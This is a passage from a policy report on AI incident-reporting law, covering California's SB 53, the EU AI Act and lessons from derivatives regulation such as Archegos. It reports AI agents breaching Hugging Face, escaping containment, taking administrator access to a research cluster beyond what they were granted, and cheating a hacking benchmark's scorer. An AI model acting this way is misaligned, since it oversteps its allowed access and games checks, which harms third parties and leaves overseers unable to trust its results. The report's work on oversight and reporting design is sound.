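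Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability increases the harm a model could do, but so do most improvements in AI, and the law can hardly be meant to cover all of them. However, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that loss-of-control incidents are possible with current models. A regulator could cite those statements to argue that the clause applies.

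A deeper problem is that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or increased the risk of a catastrophe, until it has investigated, yet the report was supposed to prompt that investigation. Until then, the developer alone decides whether it must report the event to the state.

The New York and Illinois laws, which share California's definition, were not yet in force. If the same thing happened in July 2027, OpenAI's lawyers would face the same doubts in three states and would have only 72 hours to resolve them in two of those states.

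### Why the European answer is disputed

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office, so no prosecution for failure to report has tested their argument.

Severity is one of two grounds for thinking that the duty did not apply. Fischer and Presta note that the hack arguably caused none of the harms that the act lists, which leaves the Commission's non-binding guidance on cybersecurity breaches as the remaining basis for the duty.

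The other is that the model mainly responsible was never on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the incident likely falls outside the reporting rules. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* makes a similar point about Article 55, whose duties begin once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never meant to release. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part, and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Whether the incident had to be reported could therefore depend on which model did what, and on whether Sol was already on the market that week. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way,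 so these are odd things for a reporting duty to depend on.

OpenAI's later filings suggest that Bastians and Herbosch are right to worry. The company filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. It filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with the company. The act does not say clearly how severe an incident must be before a report is due.

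The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW points out that there is no obvious deadline when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but without any concrete consequence. A company can still report such behavior, and the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a company that stays silent would have a respectable legal argument for doing so.

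### Harm, near misses and behaviour

A law could start the duty to report at any of several points as an accident develops. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, describes these points. A hazard is a flaw in a system. It becomes a situation once the system comes into contact with the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm.

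A harm trigger is the easiest to apply, because a death or a large financial loss is hard to overlook and few people will dispute that it matters. It also produces few reports. But those reports come too late to prevent the harm, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the government would learn little from them, since the public will already know about an event that killed many people or cost a billion dollars.

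Requiring reports of near misses means a regulator can learn from events before serious harm occurs. But someone has to judge what might have happened, which is harder for AI than for aircraft. Two planes that pass 100 metres apart have plainly had a near miss. When an AI agent gains unintended access to the internet and does little there, one engineer may see a narrowly avoided disaster and another a configuration error.

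A behaviour trigger avoids that judgement because the developer reports specified conduct, such as an agent getting past a restriction its operator imposed, whatever the outcome. The federal agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident works roughly like this, although deciding whether an action is "significant", as the definition requires, still involves some of that judgement.

OpenAI proposed its own trigger in August 2026, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The table compares how the four triggers would probably apply to events of 2026.

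| Event | Harm, as California defines it | Near miss | Agent defeats a restriction | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet against the rules (late May) | No | Arguable | Yes | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents gain administrator access to one of its own research clusters (July) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
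| Anthropic's model submits 20 real visa applications (May and August) | No | Arguable | Probably | Probably not |

OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the break-in to OpenAI's own research cluster, because that involved no third party. Yet a legal duty to report matters most for events inside the company. Hugging Face had a security team, logs and strong reasons to publish, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed agents taking over its cluster.

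The late-May warning is the clearest example of how an earlier reporting trigger could help. Suppose the law had required a report within 15 days, California's deadline, whenever an agent reached the internet in breach of its restrictions, and OpenAI's team saw this happen on 31 May. The report would have been due on 15 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. A near-miss rule might well have produced no report, because the people who saw the behaviour did not tell others how significant it was, and the people who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. A report in June might not have prevented the attack, since an official would have had to read it, see what OpenAI's own managers missed, and ask the company to stop. But writing it would have forced someone at OpenAI to investigate the behaviour and say what it was.

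A behaviour trigger can generate too many reports. METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, as Arnold and Llerena recount. If every attempt required a form, the office in Sacramento would soon have the same problem as the American swap repositories, with their billion repeated messages. METR proposes a more selective approach, in which companies would systematically log misbehaviour by agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

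A workable law could divide the reports in the same way. Developers would send a short notice at once when an agent affects an outside system, gains administrator access that nobody gave it, or tampers with its own logs. They would count lesser cases by type and report the totals at fixed intervals. Regulators would also need a rule for what counts as one incident, since the July attack could be counted as one event, as 700 agents or as 17,000 actions. To keep the counts meaningful, actions that share a cause could be grouped under one reference number, just as all the messages about a swap share its unique code.

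### The argument over scope

California's emergency office defends the narrow definition. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The bill was deliberately restrained. An earlier California Assembly analysis described its approach as "light-touch" and called the bill narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, after eight members of Congress wrote to him that the dangers it addressed were "hypothetical".

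Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the most considered case for restraint in *Trust but Verify*. Lawmakers face what they call an evidence dilemma because AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The dilemma is a good reason to hesitate over mandatory audits or shutdown switches, which are expensive and hard to undo, but a much weaker reason to hesitate over incident reports, which take little work to write and are meant to supply the evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

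Wei and Heim give a different argument for a narrow duty. Reporting can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible for harm, but few systems do both because the two aims require conflicting designs. People who fear a fine are less candid. On this view, a state might do best with a small mandatory duty to report grave harm and a separate voluntary channel for everything else.

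The record of voluntary disclosure so far is mixed. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, far sooner than SB 53 would have required. But when Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and that other developers' silence did not show they had nothing to disclose. Meta and Google have since disclosed escapes too. A voluntary channel is worth having, but a regulator can't learn much from a lack of reports.

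Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, has shifted his position. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress at the time, and his claim is difficult to check because SB 1047 was vetoed and never tested on a hard case.

Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year and recommend changes, but it does not require the same for the definition of a critical safety incident. Changing that definition will take a new act of the legislature, and the law does not require anyone to propose one.

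The companies at the centre of the affair now also support a wider duty. Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law requiring AI firms to disclose hacks by their agents, and OpenAI made its request on 21 August. Critics pointed out that OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and had backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. A journalist at *Business Insider* observed that the request also let OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking. These are fair comments about motive, but they don't affect whether the law should cover models before release, and since July it has been hard to argue that it shouldn't.

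GovAI, a research institute, went further in its September brief. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, and incidents that models cause in training, evaluation and internal use. Its other recommendations concern what should happen around a report:

- Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Investigators should be able to tell more reliably which agent took an action.
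- The law should specify which data developers must preserve.
- Governments should pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.
- Developers should plan how to fix failures, regulators should check that they do, and the whole industry should hear the lessons.

These measures support one another. A near miss has no victim who could supply separate records, so the quality of the report depends on the logs the developer has kept. GovAI proposes the safe harbour to address the worry that companies won't report candidly, but a pilot would be needed to find out whether they trust it.

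Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping a broad reporting duty manageable by requiring only a short notice at first for most events. The duty could cover anything unexpected, anything that reveals advanced ability in biology or hacking, and any security failure. Only the gravest events would require detailed disclosure immediately, and officials could ask for more about the rest once the developer had the problem under control. Arnold and Llerena also want the regulator to have power to revise the list of reportable events, because some kinds will stop being informative once everyone understands them. This seems the best of the available designs. Swap reporting works similarly, since the duty covers every swap but inspectors ask for a firm's full files on only a few.

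### Reports on what models can do

The government learns about a model from an incident report only after the model has done something, however broad the trigger for reporting. Companies must file capability reports whether or not anything has gone wrong, and these reports can cover a model's training, test results and use inside the company.

The United States briefly had such a duty at the federal level. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require reports from companies training or planning to train very large models. They had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure state laws later used. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting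 the information every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became a final rule. California's law did not replace this part of the order, because it does not require developers to report that a training run has begun.

A test score can mislead unless the report also describes how the models got their answers and the setting they ran in. The test in July, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. By the time of the attack, most of the agents that had joined in could produce correct answers by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had got them. A report that gave only the score would have overstated how well the models solved the tasks and left out their ability to break into another company. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure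 during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Without a description of the setting, a regulator could not compare one developer's result with another's, or with the same developer's result three months earlier.

Internal use has received the most attention this year. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The guide recommends that a developer write a risk report whenever it begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in the report that this use is safe. The report should give indicators for each source of danger, and can generally concentrate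 on the most capable or riskiest model. Companies would mostly give information about threats from their own staff to regulators in confidence. Maheshwari and colleagues designed the format so that one report could satisfy California, New York and the EU's code of practice, which would also make reports easier to compare.

New York will require summaries of internal-use risk much as California does, but a developer will need the regulator's agreement to report on a schedule other than quarterly, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's SB 53 doesn't define internal use, so a developer could argue that a model still being tested, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, is not yet in use. Lending a model to an outside company mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger a public transparency report.

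A company that must summarise only the assessments it chooses to make also has an incentive to assess less. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments. Fixed dates also help, because they remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

### What a record of open positions adds

The guide from Maheshwari and colleagues ties its reports to an event, the arrival of a new model. European derivatives regulators learned to want more than reports of events. Every working day, an EU trade repository gives the authorities a record of every derivative that is still open, with its latest terms, valuation and collateral. A separate file contains the messages that firms sent that day.

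Suppose two funds each open one €10 million swap a week for a year. One fund keeps them all. The other ends each swap after a week, just before it opens the next. Their new-trade reports look the same, with 52 swaps totaling €520 million. At the end of the year, the record of open contracts shows €520 million outstanding for the first fund and €10 million for the second. An analyst could calculate this from the messages for every opening, change and termination, but one lost message would make the total wrong until somebody noticed. The record also shows when each contract was last valued, so a swap that a bank has stopped valuing stands out.

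A model can change in the same way after the first report on it. It might enter internal use in March with 50 staff and no internet access. By June the company could be running thousands of copies at once, with wider access and some of the monitoring switched off, and at no point would it have introduced a new model. A state report for AI would list every model above the law's threshold that a developer is training, testing or using, with these fields:

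1. A permanent identifier for the model, and the identifier of any model it was built from.
2. Its status: in training, under test, in internal use, released or withdrawn.
3. The computing power used to train it so far.
4. The dates on which training and internal use began, and the date of the last major change.
5. The latest test results for hacking, biology and autonomous action, with the version of the test, the tools and computing power the model was allowed, and the safeguards in force.
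6. The number of people with access, and the largest number of copies running at once.
7. What the model is permitted to reach, such as the internet, the company's own code or the training of other models.
8. Any activity that runs without monitoring, and the reason.
9. The number of times since the last report that the model got past a restriction, by severity, with a zero entered if there were none.

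A well-run developer should already have most of these facts, so the report would take much less work than a written risk assessment. The report would not replace the assessment, because a list of facts contains no argument that the model is safe.

If OpenAI had filed this report on 30 June 2026 for the research model behind the July attack, it might have written in field 7 that many of its test environments had no internet access, and in field 8 that its monitors of the models' reasoning did not cover the cybersecurity tests. An official would have been right to ask about that gap in monitoring, because OpenAI has since found that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Field 9 should have included at least the events of late May, but the staff who saw them might never have told whoever filled in the form, who could then have entered zero in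 good faith. A quarterly report would also have been useless during the attack, which was over in six days, so the regulator would have needed the immediate notice.

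## Setting thresholds, exemptions and start dates

Even a well-chosen list of reportable events won't produce reports from exempt firms or about events that happen before the law takes effect. Lawmakers usually have a good reason for each exemption, but problems arise when one firm benefits from several at once, as Archegos Capital Management did before it collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion.

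### How Archegos made its bets

Archegos began as a hedge fund called Tiger Asia. After settling an insider trading case with the SEC in 2012, it returned its outside investors' money and became a family office, a company that manages one family's wealth. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) puts Archegos's assets at $500 million in 2013 and almost $10 billion at the end of 2020.

Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank pays its client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank any fall, along with a fee. The client first puts up a fraction of the shares' value, called the initial margin. The bank usually buys the shares so that its gains and losses on them offset those on the swap.

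Suppose a fund with $100 million wants to bet on a company that has 100 million shares, each trading at $50. The fund goes to five banks, gives each $20 million as margin, and gets a swap from each on 2 million shares, worth $100 million. It then gains and loses as if it owned 10 million shares, a tenth of the company. If the price rises 10%, the banks owe the fund $50 million, and if it falls 10%, the fund owes them the same amount, which is half its money. A 20% fall takes all of it. The banks bear any further loss, and they hold 10 million shares between them that they all want to sell. Until then, each bank may know only about its own swap on 2% of the company.

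Archegos built up exposure of around six times its capital in this way. Some of its banks asked for very little margin. At Credit Suisse, the average margin on Archegos's swaps fell from 20% to 7.5% in 2019. At that rate, the fund in the example could have bet more than $1.3 billion. On 22 March 2021 one of Archegos's main stocks fell by nearly 7% and kept falling. The banks demanded more money, and on 26 March Archegos failed to pay. Two of its stocks dropped more than 27% that day as the banks sold. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.9 billion.

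### Three rules that missed the same position

At least three American rules might have revealed what Archegos was doing.

| Rule | What it requires | Why it missed Archegos |
|---|---|---|
| Fund reporting | Hedge funds and other private funds report confidentially to federal regulators on their operations and strategies | Family offices are exempt |
| Disclosure of large stakes | Anyone who owns more than 5% of a company's shares must disclose it | Exposure through swaps did not count |
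| SEC swap reporting | Firms report swaps on single shares to a repository | The duty began on 8 November 2021, over seven months after the collapse |

The CFTC's repositories did not cover Archegos's swaps on single shares, because the SEC regulates those. According to an SEC complaint that ESMA cites, by the end of March 2021 Archegos had exposure to more than half the shares of five companies, counting swaps and shares together. That is ten times the level at which an ordinary shareholder must disclose a stake.

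Each gap had a reasonable explanation, though the late start was the hardest to defend. Fund reporting grew out of rules that protect investors, and a family office has no outside investors to protect. Disclosure of large stakes is mainly meant to show who might control a company, and a swap normally carries no voting rights. On the late start, BloombergQuint's *Archegos Exposes SEC Blind Spots, Dithering on Market Oversight* reports that the SEC approved a plan for its repositories about five years after Dodd-Frank, but did not finish the rules on who must report until 2019, and then gave firms until November 2021 to comply. In 2015 two Republican commissioners publicly complained that the delay had left a "void".

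Congress required an exemption for family offices but let the SEC define them, and after heavy lobbying by wealthy investors the agency did so within a year of Dodd-Frank. The exemption therefore took effect a decade before the swap reports that could have made it safe. If those reports had existed, the banks would have filed them, and Archegos's own exempt status would have mattered much less. Dan Berkovitz, then a CFTC commissioner, told BloombergQuint that the "no-investor, no-harm rationale" no longer worked because the sector had grown too big.

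Someone drafting a reporting law can look for this kind of overlap before the law passes by inventing a firm that would be dangerous if nobody could see it, then testing it against every rule as of the date each takes effect. Checking the exemptions one at a time would not have revealed the gap in the Archegos case, because each one looks harmless if the other rules are working.

### What the European data contained

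In the EU, all swaps were already reportable, including those on single shares, and family offices were not exempt. Whenever Archegos traded a swap with a bank in the EU, the bank had to report it. After the collapse, ESMA checked these reports and found Archegos in the records of eight firms belonging to six banking groups.

The build-up was easy to see. From mid-January to mid-March 2021, the notional amount of Archegos's swaps with these banks rose by about 365%. (The study set aside an apparent fall at the start of the year, which happened only because UK firms had stopped reporting to the EU.) On 26 February, five stocks made up 80% of the firm's long exposure (its bets that prices would rise). In one stock, Archegos's exposure on 17 March was 35 times the size of its first trade in August, and the share price had risen 80% in about six weeks. A week before the default, the reported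 swaps on that stock alone were almost twice its average daily trading volume, so the banks could not have sold quickly without pushing the price down.

*Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*, published in the week of the study, reported that risk managers doubted data collected by regulators would prevent a repeat of the Archegos collapse. Only supervisors could see the reports on each firm, so the banks lending to Archegos could not use them. It is also much easier to find a dangerous firm in the data after it has failed, when people know which firm to look for.

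This is a strong objection to the idea that reporting prevents collapses, but it does not show that the European rule was useless. Banks had to report by the next working day, and ESMA used weekly records of open positions, so an official looking for fast-growing, concentrated bets in February could have found this one. Nobody in Washington could have done so, and several American officials privately told BloombergQuint that even after Archegos failed, they were struggling to review it for lack of information.

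### An exemption that regulators chose on purpose

Some exemptions work reasonably well. A commodity trade option gives a business the right to buy or sell a physical commodity it deals in, such as gas or grain, at an agreed price. Dodd-Frank's definition of a swap includes commodity options, so a power company that paid for the right to buy gas the following winter had entered a swap under the law. In 2012 the CFTC exempted these options from most swap rules if the buyer was a commercial user of the commodity and the parties intended physical delivery.

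At first, the exemption still required firms that were not dealers to file a short annual notice, Form TO, if nobody had reported their options to a repository. The form gave the types of commodity involved and the approximate value of what was exchanged. In March 2016 the CFTC abolished the form and confirmed that these firms did not have to report individual trade options either. It had concluded that the form was a burden, especially for small businesses, and did little to help its staff monitor the market. It also dropped a proposal to make a firm send a notice if its trade options passed $1 billion in a year.

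The CFTC was probably right to drop the form, for two reasons that did not apply to Archegos. A power company can use only so much gas, which limits the size of its options, whereas Archegos's swaps were limited only by how much the banks would let it bet. And a dealer on the other side of a trade option still has to report it. But an option between two commercial firms is not reported to a repository. The agency's decision to give up the $1 billion notice is harder to understand, because the notice would have been an easy way to find out whether that part of the market had become large.

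The same two questions apply to any developer that an AI law exempts: what limits the harm its model could do, and who else would report it? A small company's revenue does not limit what its model can do, and often nobody else has a duty to report.

### The compute and revenue lines

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. In the findings in AGORA's copy of the act, the legislature says it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but concedes that these companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

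Amendments in the legislature made the bill's thresholds harder to meet and harder to change. According to a California Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations changing which developers the law covers, leaving only annual recommendations from the Department of Technology.

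Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer knows roughly how many operations training will use before it begins, and a number is hard to dispute. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a sympathetic commentary from a free-market think tank, warned that a fixed threshold would miss new models that are just as powerful but need less compute, while still catching older, less efficient ones. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, as the commentary assumed, a developer could match a 10^26 model of September 2025, when Newsom signed the law, with half the compute by January 2027. The actual pace in 2026 has probably been faster.

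Other researchers worried that the threshold would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. A threshold can cover too many models and still miss important ones. As chips get cheaper, many ordinary models can cross it, while a very efficient developer can produce one of the best models in the world and stay below it.

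In December 2026 it became clear that efficient developers were already doing this. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set records on benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

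### How SB 53 counts later training

SB 53 might still cover these models because it adds together the computation used at different stages of training. Its total includes the original training run, in which the model learns from a huge body of text (pretraining), and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the act's threshold.

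This rule is sensible because a developer could otherwise avoid the law by moving work from one stage to the next. But it does not bring the Claude models back under the law. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the company's figures already include training after the first stage.

Anthropic very likely remains a frontier developer, because Kaplan's statement is consistent with its largest models having used more than 10^26 operations, and one such model is enough to qualify. But a frontier developer must report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the rules on release reports and internal-use summaries are also limited to frontier models. If a Claude model below that threshold caused a disaster, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it.

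Outsiders also have trouble telling which side of the line a model is on. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The commenter Vladimir Nesov revised his estimate for one family of Claude models after the news. He had assumed about 650 billion parameters in use at a time and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks 450 billion and 60 may be closer, which gives about 7 × 10^25. These are one person's guesses, but both were plausible from public information, and they fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold. If the state receives no report on a model, it can't easily check whether the developer had to file one.

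### Five invented models

The table takes five invented models through SB 53.

| Model | Training operations | Developer's revenue last year | Public report at release | Regular internal-use summary | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a large company's flagship | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes, with risk assessments | Yes | Yes |
| B: a newer, more capable model from the same company | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | No | No | Voluntary |
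| C: a start-up's model | 7 × 10^25, then 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | $200 million | Yes, basic facts only | No | Yes |
| D: an agent that a small firm makes from another company's open-weight model | 2 × 10^26 by the original developer, 10^24 by the firm | $50 million | No | No | None from the firm |
| E: a model that only its developer's staff use | 1.5 × 10^26 | $400 million, on course for $2 billion this year | No | Not until next year | Yes |

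In a quarter with no incidents and no releases, only model A triggers a report. The state would hear about C and E only after something had gone badly wrong with them. E is missing from the regular summaries because the law's revenue test uses the previous calendar year. A company that grows fivefold in a year can therefore go up to twelve months without the heavier duties, while it is changing fastest.

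The companies that made B and D may never have to report on them. B is the Claude case. In D, the model as a whole is over the threshold, but the small firm contributed only about half a percent of the computing and so does not seem to be a frontier developer. The original developer is one, but it would have to report an incident that pertains to its model only after discovering it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the original developer generally can't see what happens on other people's computers.

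*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) concentrates on cases like D. The memo, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responds to New York's RAISE Act but applies equally to California. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. About half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things such as browse the web or control a computer. How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on these tools and permissions, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

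### Ways to close the gaps

The cheapest fix is to require any company that has trained a frontier model to report critical safety incidents involving any of its models. This would cover B immediately and cost small developers nothing, since the company already has to have a reporting process. A Michigan proposal, House Bill 4668, takes a similar approach. According to Reason Foundation, the bill ignores compute and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Total spending is a better indicator of whether a company can afford to comply than the size of one training run, though a drafter would have to define which spending counts.

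Neither change covers a small company with a dangerous model. A law could do so by using capability as the trigger, for instance by covering any model that passes a set level on tests of hacking or biology. Matias and Zhang prefer to look at a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Kaplan, who was discussing limits on development rather than reporting duties, also wants to combine several measures: a model's final abilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is helping to build new systems.

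Kaplan's figures show why relying on a single measure from early in training would be a mistake. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training). Yet Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. He also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, much as the 5% rule gave investors who wanted secrecy a reason to use swaps.

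Capability triggers have a weakness too, because a model's score depends on the test. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the amount of computing an agent may use during a test changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could therefore use little computing in the test. Developers also can't know the score before training, yet the California Department of Technology must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them. These are good reasons to keep the compute threshold and add capability as an alternative trigger, with the regulator specifying the test and its computing budget.

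It is unclear whether regular updates should raise or lower the compute threshold. Raising it would keep the number of covered models manageable as more large models are trained, but lowering it would cover models that reach the same capabilities with less compute. Lawmakers could set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest training run so far, which would limit the number of covered models but miss even more of the efficient ones. They therefore need evidence about what models on either side of the threshold can do before they update it.

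California's process for collecting that evidence is slow. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and it said it would review only public comments received before 1 June 2026. That deadline fell before the attack on Hugging Face and six months before Kaplan's disclosure. The department can still take both into account, because the act tells it to assess recent evidence, but the legislature would then have to pass a new law to change the number. Giving an agency that power, as the original bill did, would save at least a year.

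Exemptions could also carry expiry dates. Suppose the SEC's family office exemption of 2011 had lapsed after five years unless the agency renewed it. In 2016 the SEC would have had to acknowledge that the industry was growing fast and that it still had no swap reports to use instead. An expiry date gives exempt firms less certainty and restarts the lobbying at each renewal, but the agency has to defend the exemption with current facts. Where an exemption relies on some other rule to provide the information, it should not begin until that rule is working. A law can also keep its start date from slipping by providing a simple default form that developers must use from a fixed day if the regulator has not finished a better one.

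The last option is to make exempt firms register. Once a year, any company that trains or substantially modifies a general-purpose model above some low level would tell the state five things:

- its name and a contact
- its revenue band
- the operations used for its largest model, to the nearest power of ten
- whether anyone can download the weights
- whether it offers agents that can act on outside systems

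The state would then learn within a year if a company had grown tenfold or moved from chatbots to agents. The history of Form TO suggests that officials may find such a form useless. But the CFTC could do without Form TO because dealers kept reporting their own trade options, and a small AI developer has no equivalent of a dealer to report on it. To limit the number of filers, the state could exempt firms that only use somebody else's model through a website or an app.

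### What this costs small developers

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that full compliance with SB 53 takes two employees who together cost $400,000 a year. That is 0.08% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, but 8% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. If the start-up only had to file a registration form that took an employee three hours at $100 an hour, it would spend $300.

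This difference is the best argument for sparing small companies the heavier duties, and politicians are making it now. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that it would burden smaller developers and so give better-funded laboratories an advantage. He noted that the cutoff is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations he associated with leading models. Four days later Kaplan's article showed that most of the year's Claude models had used less than a tenth of 10^27. A cutoff of 10^25 would therefore be much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested, though he may still be right about the costs.

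California is now considering broader rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing throughout training and deployment. Reporting and testing should have different thresholds. A start-up can file a short form and tell the state if its agent breaks into somebody's network, but continuous outside testing could cost it more than it earns. Reporting requirements can also produce useless filings. Reason Foundation warns that the existing quarterly summaries may become routine paperwork that nobody learns from, and a registration form for thousands of small firms would deserve the same criticism if it grew to ten pages.

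## Keeping cross-border and affiliate activity in view

A company that meets every threshold in a reporting law can still drop out of a regulator's view by moving its activity to another country or to another company in the same group. After 2013, the largest US banks moved much of their swaps business out of reach of most American rules in this way. They kept trading about as much as before, and in many cases changed only a few words in their contracts.

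### How US banks removed the guarantees

Dodd-Frank lets the CFTC write rules against evasion, but the agency still had to turn the act's "direct and significant" standard for foreign activity into a test that bank lawyers could apply to an affiliate in London. In July 2013 guidance, it based the test on the parent company's guarantee, a promise that the parent in New York would pay if the affiliate could not. Greenberger (2018), in *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks’ Regulatory Alchemy*, explains that the industry's standard contract had assumed such guarantees since 1992. The test therefore seemed likely to cover nearly everything. Greenberger, a law professor who once ran the CFTC's trading division, strongly opposes what the banks did next.

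The test was weak because a bank could delete a guarantee. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, a Reuters investigation (Levinson, 2015), found that the banks had fought for a narrow definition of "guarantee" and relied on a footnote under which only "explicit" promises of support counted.

Suppose a New York bank's London affiliate regularly trades interest rate swaps with a French bank.

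1. At first the New York parent guarantees the affiliate, so US rules apply to these swaps even though both parties are in Europe.
2. In August 2013 ISDA, the swaps industry's trade association, privately circulates standard wording that removes the guarantee. The New York bank asks the French bank to sign it.
3. The affiliate no longer counts as guaranteed. Its new swaps escape most of the US rules, including the one that requires common swaps to trade on open electronic platforms.
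4. Market statistics now show a trade between two European banks.

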